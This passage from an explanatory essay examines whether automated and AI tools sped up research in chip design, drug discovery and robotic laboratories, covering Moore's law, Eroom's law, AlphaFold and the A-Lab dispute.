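Progress in chips stayed roughly exponential and never exploded, which seems to support Erdil and Barnett, but the design tools may still have made a large difference. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 1,450-fold between 1990 and 2011. If each designer had kept producing 4,000 gates a year, a team would have had to grow by the same factor to fill the chip. With the productivity gains in the roadmap's model, it had to grow only about fivefold.

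No company could have hired 1,450 times as many designers, so without the tools the trend might well have stalled. The tools made each designer far more productive, but each new generation of chips also required far more design work. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so the trend stayed steady. A steady trend can therefore hide a large contribution from automation, and the same may be true of the steady trend in AI capability.

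A stall was likely but not certain. The density of chips depends mainly on manufacturing, and a memory chip repeats the same small circuit billions of times, so memory could have become denser without many more designers. Companies might also have sold standard processors and left the differences between products to software. But new factories are expensive, and chipmakers can recover the cost only if customers want the chips, so denser chips that nobody knew how to use would not have paid for the next factory. The 2001 edition of the ITRS says that "fill the fab" had been the rallying cry for design tools for this reason.

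Chips also show what a feedback loop does when machines supply only part of the research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort, by Bloom and colleagues' measure, doubled about four times. If effort was already growing at that rate before 1971, r was about 5. Their other industry-wide estimates give values between roughly 4.5 and 7, all far above the threshold of 1. If chips could have done all the research, so that each doubling of density doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

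Chip progress did not explode, because research effort grew only as fast as companies could pay for more people and equipment. Strong complementarity between computing and other inputs would explain why faster chips were not enough, but so would a small share of research costs going to computing. Even if σ were exactly 1, an r of 5 would not produce an explosion as long as computing made up less than about a fifth of the cost of chip research. Chip design is good evidence that a loop can have a high r without exploding when people do much of the work, but on its own it does not show how strong the bottlenecks were.

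### Where the work went

As software took over layout, engineers spent more of their effort checking designs. By 2001, according to the ITRS, microprocessor projects had twice as many verification engineers as designers. Verification is difficult because a circuit that stores 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so engineers can simulate only a tiny fraction of what it might do. In 2011 the ITRS described verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

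More recent figures suggest that the crisis never ended. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells verification software, 14% of custom chip projects produced a chip that worked the first time, down from 24% two years earlier. Three-quarters of the projects were behind schedule. Chips have become more complicated faster than the tools have improved.

Software also became a large part of chip development. In 2011, the programs needed to control a phone chip added $14.1 million to the $25.7 million cost of designing the hardware. In embedded systems, such as the electronics inside a car, software could account for 80% or more of the total development cost.

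Manufacturing used to be the quick and relatively cheap part of developing a new chip. In 2001, a set of manufacturing stencils and test equipment cost about $1 million, while the design cost tens of millions. Production took weeks, while design and verification took months or years. An advanced chip now spends three months or more in the factory, and building the factory takes much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It expected its first three Arizona plants to cost more than $65 billion. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because hardware improvements have to wait for construction and manufacturing on this scale.

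### AI as a design tool

The best-known claim about AI in chip design comes from *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021). Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts who needed months. Google used the system on its own AI chips, so AI helped design the hardware that would train later AI.

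Other engineers disputed the result. Kahng, who had co-chaired the roadmap's design group, tried to reproduce it with Cheng and colleagues in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Companies already had placement software, so the gain should be measured against the best existing tool, and an improvement over months of human work can look much smaller by that measure.

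The same problem arises with a Google DeepMind system described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025). The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming AI chip, and Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct. But ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so the AI's contribution was finding it at an earlier stage.

Language models can also write circuit descriptions directly, in languages such as Verilog. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), by Pinckney, Deng and colleagues at Nvidia, tested them on 783 tasks. The best model solved no more than 34% of the code-writing tasks at the first attempt, and verification was among the hardest kinds of work. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do today. Progress on verification would matter most, because it now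 takes so much of the engineers' effort. None of these papers measures how much time or money AI saves on an entire chip project.

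## DNA sequencing, robotic screening and the output of new medicines

Drug research tools improved about as fast as chips did, and DNA sequencing improved even faster. But while better tools kept chip progress steady, the number of new medicines per dollar of research fell for sixty years. Drug research is the most dramatic example supporting Erdil and Barnett's argument, although much of the fall had causes other than complementarity between tasks.

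### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists then look for a candidate, a molecule that acts on the target and might make a safe drug, and test it in cells and animals. If it passes, three phases of human trials follow. A phase I trial enrols about 50 people to find a safe dose. A phase II trial enrols about 235 patients to look for signs that the drug works, and a phase III trial enrols about 630 to measure the benefit more reliably. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

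Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, calculated these averages from 2000 to 2018 data. They also estimated how long each stage takes, what it costs per drug and how often drugs pass it.

| Stage | Time | Cost for one drug | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before human trials | 2.6 years | $11.8 million | 68% |
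| Phase I | 2.3 years | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase II | 2.8 years | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase III | 3.2 years | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 1.4 years | $2.6 million | 88% |

The stages overlap, so the whole path takes slightly less than ten years, about seven of them after phase I begins. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer estimate of 10.5 years from phase I to approval for 2011 to 2020. Of the candidates that enter the first stage in the table, 8.5% reach the market.

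Developing one successful drug costs $172.7 million on average, including studies after approval. The average rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failed drugs included, and to $879.3 million with the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. Other estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, depending on the disease, the data and the assumptions.

Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that work before human trials makes up 27% of the cost once failures are included. They took the ratio of preclinical to clinical costs from an earlier study instead of measuring it, and they give no separate figures for finding a target and a candidate. In a 2010 model of the industry, Paul and colleagues assumed that getting from a target to a candidate ready for animal tests would take four and a half years and $13.5 million per project, and that about half of the projects would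 fail.

### The tools that became cheaper

Most of the automation happened in the early stages. Chemists used to make one molecule at a time, but with combinatorial chemistry they join sets of building blocks in every possible combination, so three sets of 100 blocks yield a million molecules. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the technique let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s.

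High-throughput screening then tests the molecules. Robots put a tiny amount of each one into its own small well with the target protein or some cells, and an instrument measures whether the molecule has any effect. The cost of testing a collection of molecules this way fell about tenfold in the roughly fifteen years after the mid-1990s. Researchers in the 1930s tested possible drugs on live animals, so the improvement since then is far greater.

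Chemists can design a molecule to fit a target protein if they know the protein's shape. They have long used X-ray crystallography to find this shape, which means growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and calculating the shape from how the X-rays scatter. By about 2010, the calculation took at least a thousand times fewer hours of work than it had fifty years earlier.

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, improved most of all. Researchers use it to find genes involved in a disease, which may suggest drug targets. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing one human genome at $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall of about 180,000-fold. Much of the saving came from machines that read millions of short fragments at once. Manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $200, and then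 for $100 or less, which would be about a million times cheaper than in 2001. These prices mostly cover the chemicals and leave out labour and analysis.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors compared improvements in DNA sequencing and robotic screening with the drug industry's output. The number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Companies were spending far more on research for each approved drug, while the number of approvals had not fallen. Bloom and colleagues, who counted the researchers behind Moore's law, also found falling research productivity in medicine.

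Scannell and his co-authors gave four explanations. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, as if a songwriter could sell a song only to people who preferred it to the Beatles and already had every Beatles record for free. The second is that cautious regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom relax the rules afterwards. The third is that companies tended to "throw money at it", adding staff and projects in the hope of reaching the market first. The fourth is that companies relied too much on basic research and brute force, expecting that if they knew the molecular target and screened enough molecules against it, they would find drugs that worked in patients.

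Complementarity alone cannot explain Eroom's law. In the formula from the opening section, a better tool at worst leaves research productivity unchanged, however low σ is. Something else must have lowered productivity, and by more than any gain from the tools. If better tools had doubled the output of drug research, other forces would have had to reduce it two-hundredfold to produce the observed decline.

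Only the fourth explanation concerns automation itself, and it goes further than Erdil and Barnett do. It implies that cheap screening may have done harm by drawing companies away from slower methods that worked better. The formula rules this out because it assumes that researchers spend their money optimally.

The decline stopped around 2010. *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell's essay for the OECD, describes a modest improvement since then. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year and now approves roughly twice as many. It approved 46 in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of the 46 had special status as rare-disease drugs, and the average new drug is now suitable for fewer patients.

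Evidence on costs is less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the finances of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had stabilised but made no lasting recovery, mainly because so many drugs still failed in late trials. It estimated the cost of developing a new drug at over $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reviews the consultancy's annual reports on large drug companies. It shows the average cost of developing a drug rising from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, while American consumer prices rose by only about half. The companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new class of drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%.

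The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before falling slightly in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). The pipeline has grown about fourfold, while approvals have only about doubled. Candidates therefore seem to have become easier to produce than successful drugs, although the two counts are not exactly comparable because the pipeline includes approved drugs that companies are testing against further diseases.

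### Why a better test can beat more molecules

Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation of how companies could test vastly more molecules and find no more drugs. A laboratory test is useful only if the molecules that do well in it also do well in patients. They measure this by predictive validity, the correlation between molecules' scores in the laboratory and their performance in people. A test with a validity of 1 ranks molecules perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

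Suppose one in every hundred molecules in a company's collection would work in patients. The company tests them in the laboratory and takes only the highest scorers into human trials. The table shows what share of the chosen molecules would work according to Scannell and Bosley's model, which assumes that laboratory scores and performance in patients both follow bell curves.

| Validity of the test | Best 1 in 1,000 chosen | Best 1 in 10,000 chosen | Best 1 in 1,000,000 chosen |
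|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 57% |

To choose the best one in 10,000 instead of the best one in 1,000, the company has to test ten times as many molecules for each one it takes forward. If the test has a validity of 0.4, this extra work raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the validity to 0.5 instead raises the success rate from 14% to 23% with no extra molecules. If the validity is only 0.1, testing even a thousand times as many molecules helps less than raising the validity to 0.2.

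Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold increase in speed as a great advance, but a change of 0.1 in validity as small and perhaps impossible to detect. A company that judged its laboratories by the number of molecules tested could therefore accept a faster test that was slightly less like the disease, and end up with fewer drugs.

A company also cannot easily make up for poor tests by using several of them. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, screening with a single test with a validity of 0.9 yields one success for every 14 molecules, while screening with three successive tests, each with a validity of 0.6, yields one for every 70. Adding a second test can even reduce the success rate among the chosen molecules if it largely repeats the first and has little to do with what happens in patients.

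The model also helps to explain why drug research became harder. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure respond to drugs much as people do, so researchers soon found good drugs for those conditions. Once the patents expired and the drugs became cheap, companies had little reason to look for more. They moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which nobody had a good laboratory model. On this account, the average validity of the laboratory models in use declined because the best ones had already led to good drugs. The recovery since 2010 also fits, because many rare diseases result from a fault in a single gene, which researchers can reproduce fairly faithfully in the laboratory.

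This account is still a hypothesis. The calculations show that a small fall in validity could have cancelled out a large gain in speed, but nobody knows how validity changed between 1950 and 2010. Measuring it properly would require giving patients a sample of the molecules that did badly in the laboratory, which no ethics committee would allow.

If the account is right, screening and disease models are complements, but how strongly they complement each other depends on the model's validity. When validity is 0.1, a company gains almost nothing by screening more molecules. When it is 0.4, testing a thousand times as many molecules raises the success rate about as much as testing ten times as many and improving validity to 0.5. No single value of σ describes both situations. Cheap screening was most valuable for diseases that researchers already understood, but companies were moving away from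 those diseases.

The bottleneck may also have lasted partly for commercial reasons. A company can patent a molecule but gets little protection for a better disease model. Once an early trial has shown that a treatment's mechanism works, competitors can target it without having paid for the model that led to it. Scannell argues that companies therefore invest too much in new chemistry and too little in finding out whether it will help patients. In 2018 they had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate. Public money for better models might correct this failure of incentives.

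### The two tests applied to sequencing

Nobody knows what share of drug research spending went to sequencing in 2001, so the output test uses an assumed share of 1%. If sequencing then became a million times cheaper, research per dollar should have risen by 2% at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, by 15% at σ = 1 and about 120-fold at σ = 1.5.

A 120-fold gain did not happen, but a gain of 2% or 15% would be too small to see in the number of drugs per dollar, which had been halving every nine years. Sequencing might be part of the reason that decline ended. If the old trend had continued from 2010 to 2025, companies would now be getting about a third as many drugs per dollar as in 2010. Even if sequencing alone had prevented this, σ would be only about 1.25, or nearly 1.5 if sequencing had started with a share of 0.1%. So cheap sequencing could replace other research only to a limited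 extent, and the test again cannot show whether σ is below 1.

Sequencing and robotic screening, like computers in the wider economy, could have had a small effect because they make up a small share of spending, even without strong complementarity. Jones shows that a slight improvement in research machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending. If sequencing makes up 1% of spending, making it 10% more productive gives about 0.1% more research. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, that share also shrinks as the machines improve, so each further improvement adds less research.

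The figures for the whole pipeline put a limit on the gains from cheaper sequencing, whatever sequencing's share of the cost. If all work before human trials became free but the trials failed as often as before, companies would save the 27% of the cost that falls in that stage, and the same money would produce 1.37 times as many drugs. Doubling the success rate of phase II would produce slightly more, about 1.4 times as many, because companies would waste less on drugs that fail there or earlier. A tool that only makes early research cheaper can therefore do little, and much less than one that picks better candidates and so avoids expensive failed trials.

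The cost-share test appears to indicate substitution. Between 2007 and 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 10,000-fold, while the annual revenue of Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, rose from about $370 million to $4.6 billion. If σ were 0.5 and the list of uses had stayed fixed, spending on sequencing should have fallen to less than a hundredth of its old level.

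But the list of uses grew. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of about half a million people, which would have cost $47 trillion at 2001 prices. Hospitals and prenatal clinics also buy sequencing, and their spending has little to do with finding drugs. Illumina's revenue overstates the growth of spending on sequencing, because the company sold other products in 2007 and later took business from its competitors. A real test would need several decades of drug companies' accounts, divided by task.

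### What the count of new drugs leaves out

Cheaper DNA sequencing has changed medicine in ways that the number of new drugs per dollar does not measure. Doctors can now identify the faulty gene in many children with unexplained illnesses, and the diagnosis benefits their families even if no company ever develops a drug for the condition. A blood test during pregnancy can detect Down's syndrome from fragments of DNA, and oncologists sequence tumours to choose between existing drugs.

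Sequencing sped up the design of COVID-19 vaccines, but they still had to be tested in people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna and its government partners had used it to design a vaccine. Human testing took nine months, from the first volunteer's dose in March to FDA authorisation in December. Trials normally last for years, but these went faster because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the phases, and so many people were catching the disease that the results came quickly. Deloitte notes that the urgency, and the willingness to work in this way, faded after the emergency. The FDA's count of 46 new drugs excludes vaccines, which a separate part of the agency approves.

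Genetic evidence helps ordinary drug research too. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose target had a known genetic link to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as drugs whose target had none. People born with a more or less active version of a gene provide a natural experiment, so genetic evidence can have higher validity than results in mice. Part of the difference may arise because the strongest genetic links are to diseases with a single, simple cause, which are probably easier to treat anyway. Common diseases usually involve many genes with small effects, and Scannell considers genetic methods much less useful for modelling them.

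The advantage also took a long time to appear. Researchers had to sequence or scan large numbers of people, match their genes to their medical records, choose targets and then spend about a decade on development. Work on most drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 must have begun before sequencing became cheap, so almost none of the benefit of cheap sequencing falls in the years covered by Eroom's law.

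Some of the measured decline also results from earlier success. Generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies may sell after a patent expires, rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. Many patients who need an antibiotic or an antidepressant can already get a good one cheaply, so a company has little to gain from inventing another that is merely as good. This can reduce investment in new drugs even if ideas for them have not become harder to find.

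Standards for testing and approving drugs also rose. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors could try experimental drugs on patients with few of today's protections, which may have been very productive but would now horrify people. Since 1962 American law has required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Each approval therefore represents more evidence than it once did, but the series counts all approvals equally, whether the drug adds a few weeks to cancer patients' lives or cures an infection. These changes could account for a good part of the hundredfold fall, though nobody has measured how much.

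### AI-designed drugs and AlphaFold

Researchers have used computers to search for drugs for decades, so AI in this field is partly a new name for old methods. Scannell expects it to help with chemistry, which was already getting easier, and to help less with choosing mechanisms that work in patients. He considers the published data on poorly understood diseases too unreliable for AI systems to learn much from. His essay predates the most capable AI systems, but better models cannot by themselves supply data that nobody has collected. *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* quotes Mark Gerstein of Yale as saying that researchers have been less successful at discovering drugs with AI than they had hoped.

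Early trial results fit Scannell's expectation. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports on 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered human trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. Nearly 90% of those that completed phase I succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II about 40% succeeded, the same as for other drugs. One would expect this if AI helped chemists make safer molecules that the body absorbs well, without helping anyone choose better targets. But only about ten of the molecules had completed phase II, too few to rule out a real improvement. The high phase I success rate may be misleading too, because most of the projects addressed well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

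If the gain in phase I is real and nothing else changes, so that 90% of candidates pass phase I instead of 60%, about 12.7% would reach the market instead of 8.5%. On Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, companies would get about 1.14 times as many drugs for the same money. Phase I is cheap and comes early, so a failure there wastes little. Deloitte regards failures in phase III as the main cause of rising costs and thinks the value of AI will depend on whether it can reduce those failures.

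Results for individual drugs have been mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial was small and short, and its main purpose was to test safety. In the same year, Recursion dropped a drug it had selected with the help of AI for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit. Takeda reported successful phase III trials of the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, whose inventors had relied heavily on computer simulation, though they aimed it at a protein that other companies already knew to be a good target.

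The AI system AlphaFold has removed almost all the work from finding a protein's shape. It predicts the shape from the protein's sequence in minutes or hours, whereas an experiment can take months or years, and Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The predictions are less reliable for flexible parts of proteins, and chemists often still need an experiment to see exactly how a drug binds.

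Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, according to Google DeepMind's summary of an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. AlphaFold seems to have helped experimenters instead of replacing them, because a rough prediction makes it easier to work out a structure from X-ray data. However, scientists who adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference.

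Protein structures are only an input to drug research, and AlphaFold's effect on new medicines will take longer to measure. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. A drug candidate that entered animal tests that month would reach the market in 2031 at the average pace.

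## Laboratories run by robots and AI

The machines described so far took over single steps of research, such as arithmetic, circuit layout or sequencing, while people passed the results from one step to the next. In some laboratories, machines now do that too. Software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they call a laboratory that works this way an "autonomous" or "self-driving" laboratory. If research is slow because people have to pass results between machines, such laboratories should be much faster.

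### Adam and its successors

The best-known early example is Adam, a robotic system that Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University in Wales. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported that Adam had generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes carry the instructions for them. Adam's software used a model of yeast's chemistry to pick out likely genes. The robots then grew normal yeast and a strain that lacked the suspected gene, with and without an added nutrient, and the software compared their growth.

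Adam grew 24 samples of each combination, in an arrangement that cancelled out differences between parts of the plate. The group's *Supporting Online Material* calls such designs impractical by hand. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, and the researchers checked the findings with their own experiments.

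People also decided what Adam could investigate, and it ran the loop by itself for only one kind of question. Two biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the model of yeast, designed the basic form of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed the genes.

King's next robot, Eve, automates the early stages of drug research. In 2018 it helped show that triclosan, a common antimicrobial, might work against malaria. Its arm can move several metres per second, but the team usually runs it more slowly because full speed is "too scary", King says in Nature's *Inside the 'self-driving' lab revolution* (2026).

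By 2024 chemists had built many such systems, mostly one-off machines for experiments that were easy to automate. Human Progress' *self driving labs are the new ai asset* reports that one of them, which optimised catalytic reactions, produced more information in five days than researchers usually get in six months. The system gathered data about reactions more than 30 times faster, but that doesn't mean it found useful catalysts 30 times faster.

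### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, which include many ceramics and battery electrodes. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 targets that calculations had predicted to be stable. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they reported that in 17 days of continuous operation it made 41 of them, which they described as novel.

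For each target, software trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it, by analogy with similar materials, and another program suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays. Further software identified what was in the sample from the pattern of scattered X-rays. If the target made up no more than half of the sample, the software worked out which ingredients had reacted along the way and proposed a recipe that avoided the unhelpful reactions.

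Other chemists soon disputed the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the pattern very badly. Three products were correctly identified but already known.

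The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned how atoms are arranged. The software had predicted ordered crystals, in which two metals occupy separate positions. Chemists already knew of crystals in which the same metals are mixed at random, and the data did not show that the A-Lab had made the ordered version instead. Five of the products belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used in several variants. The database of predictions contained only ordered crystals, because the calculations cannot represent a position that holds a fraction of an atom. The software could therefore treat a material as new even if chemists had described its disordered version decades earlier.

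Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* (2026) that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 identifications and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which brings the count to 36 of 57 targets.

So they conceded most of the criticism about novelty. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues want evidence of the predicted order before anyone claims to have made a new material.

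According to the corrected figures, the feedback loop contributed little. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 materials, and only six depended on the software learning from failed attempts. Most of the A-Lab's success came from automating the work of a chemist who looks up a similar recipe and tries it.

### What limited the A-Lab

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes. Each X-ray scan took eight minutes, so the scans needed about two days of machine time. Heating was much slower. Each batch took more than two hours to reach 300°C, spent another four hours at its full temperature, and then had to cool. The laboratory had four furnaces, each with room for eight samples.

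Slow reactions were also the main reason for failure, affecting 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab clearly failed to make. Longer heating might help, but it would take up still more furnace time. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

With more money, a laboratory could add furnaces more easily than it could secure reliable identification of its samples, which Leeman and colleagues name as a bottleneck. The robots made the samples in 17 days, but a corrected account of what the samples were took more than two years to appear. Much of that time probably went on correspondence and peer review instead of chemistry. Even so, if the laboratory had produced ten times as many doubtful samples, the chemists would have had ten times as many to check.

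Choosing which materials to make will matter more as predicting them gets easier. Google DeepMind has published up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. At 57 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 1,800 years to try them all. Making a material is also only the start of finding a use for it. The 17-day run did not test whether any of the powders would make a better battery.

### A protein experiment with GPT-5

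Autonomous laboratories have done best where the experiment consists of mixing liquids and a single number measures success. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to try to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next mixtures.

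The system tested 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and beat the previous best result after three. A human team would have needed months or years to test as many, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Ran Itself*. OpenAI and Ginkgo say the final cost of the protein was about 40% lower, so the same money buys about 1.7 times as much.

Comparing the result with the best earlier method is a fairer test than comparing it with untrained people or an old machine. The result also improves something that users of the technique care about. But the improvement is far smaller than the increase in the number of experiments, as one would expect if each additional mixture tends to provide less information than the last. Proteins made this way are only one input to other research.

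### Why most bench work stays manual

Most laboratory procedures could probably be automated, but scientists run many of them too rarely for automation to save money. Suppose an engineer needs forty hours, at $100 an hour, to set up a robot for a new procedure, and each run then saves a technician an hour of work, worth $50. The laboratory has to run the procedure 80 times to recover the $4,000 setup cost. It also has to keep the procedure the same across those runs, but researchers often change what they do next after seeing a result.

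A drug company that screens half a million molecules with the same test easily passes that threshold, as does one that tests patients' samples from large vaccine trials. Merck reported a tenfold gain in efficiency after it rebuilt its sample testing around automation, according to R&D World, and the system has handled more than 1.1 million samples. Another account of the project reported a 25% reduction in rote tasks, so the tenfold figure probably doesn't mean staff now do a tenth of the work.

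But a plant biologist may cross two strains one week, dissect seedlings the next and then spend a month at a microscope. If a machine took over her gene cloning, she would have more time for the microscope, but she would still have to do everything else. Ashu Singhal, a co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments roughly into thirds. He thinks companies should automate the first third, which is repetitive, and send the second to outside contractors. The last third is one-off work that may never repay the cost of automating it. Singhal has a commercial interest in this view, because Benchling sells software to the scientists who would remain, but the arithmetic above supports it.

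Surveys suggest that even ordinary automation is far from complete. The Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences nonprofit, found that only 1% of professionals in the field said AI had value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. About 13% saw value in using it to automate experiments and scientific workflows, compared with 54% for regulatory submissions and reporting.

*Why R&D automation doesn't always translate into smoother workflows* (Buntz, 2025) collects several more surveys, funded by companies that sell laboratory products. In one, 56% of laboratories tracked the use of their equipment by hand, and only 30% monitored it in real time. In another, only 37% of respondents at small companies had connected more than 60% of their instruments to a data system. These surveys do not count closed-loop laboratories, but the software in such a laboratory needs to receive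 the results of each experiment to choose the next one.

Scientists also spend 15% to 25% of their time moving data between systems, according to an analysis that Buntz cites. Eliminating this work would let them do between 1.2 and 1.3 times as much research if they divided their time among their other tasks in the same proportions as before.

Slow adoption may therefore be enough to explain why autonomous laboratories have not sped up science as a whole. FORTRAN spread among its early users within a year and a half, but 17 years after Adam, most biologists still work by hand. This makes autonomous laboratories weak evidence for Erdil and Barnett's argument. However, complementarity may partly explain the slow adoption, because a machine that does only some of the steps is worth less to a laboratory that still has to staff the rest.

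### A trial with 153 beginners

AI can also help with bench work by advising the person who does it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of biology tasks without a teacher. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

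Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but AI may still have made some difference.

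Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps monitored within the tasks. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

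The beginners seem to have lacked knowledge as well as manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. But growing cells, the task that experts had expected to depend most on practised hands, turned out to be easier than they had thought. In a task that required analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, which is a failure of knowledge. Better models could correct such mistakes, and AI companies have released much better ones since 2025.

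The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps professional researchers. An experienced biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner, because she can spot bad suggestions and already has the manual skills, or less, because she already knows much of what it would tell her.

### Would general-purpose robots remove the limit?

A robot that could learn a new procedure from written instructions or a video would make even rare procedures worth automating. If setup took half an hour instead of forty hours, the laboratory in the earlier example would make up that time on the first run. AI models that write and correct the robots' programs could provide some of this benefit sooner, using machines that laboratories already own.

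Most of the evidence that such robots are close comes from the companies that build them. The chief executive of Medra, a robotics company, says its systems can operate more than 75% of the instruments that scientists already use. But to do experiments, a robot also has to handle delicate tissue, notice when something looks wrong and recover from its mistakes. Even the A-Lab, which had one fixed set of procedures, needed people to load its powders, clean its sample holders and deal with faults.

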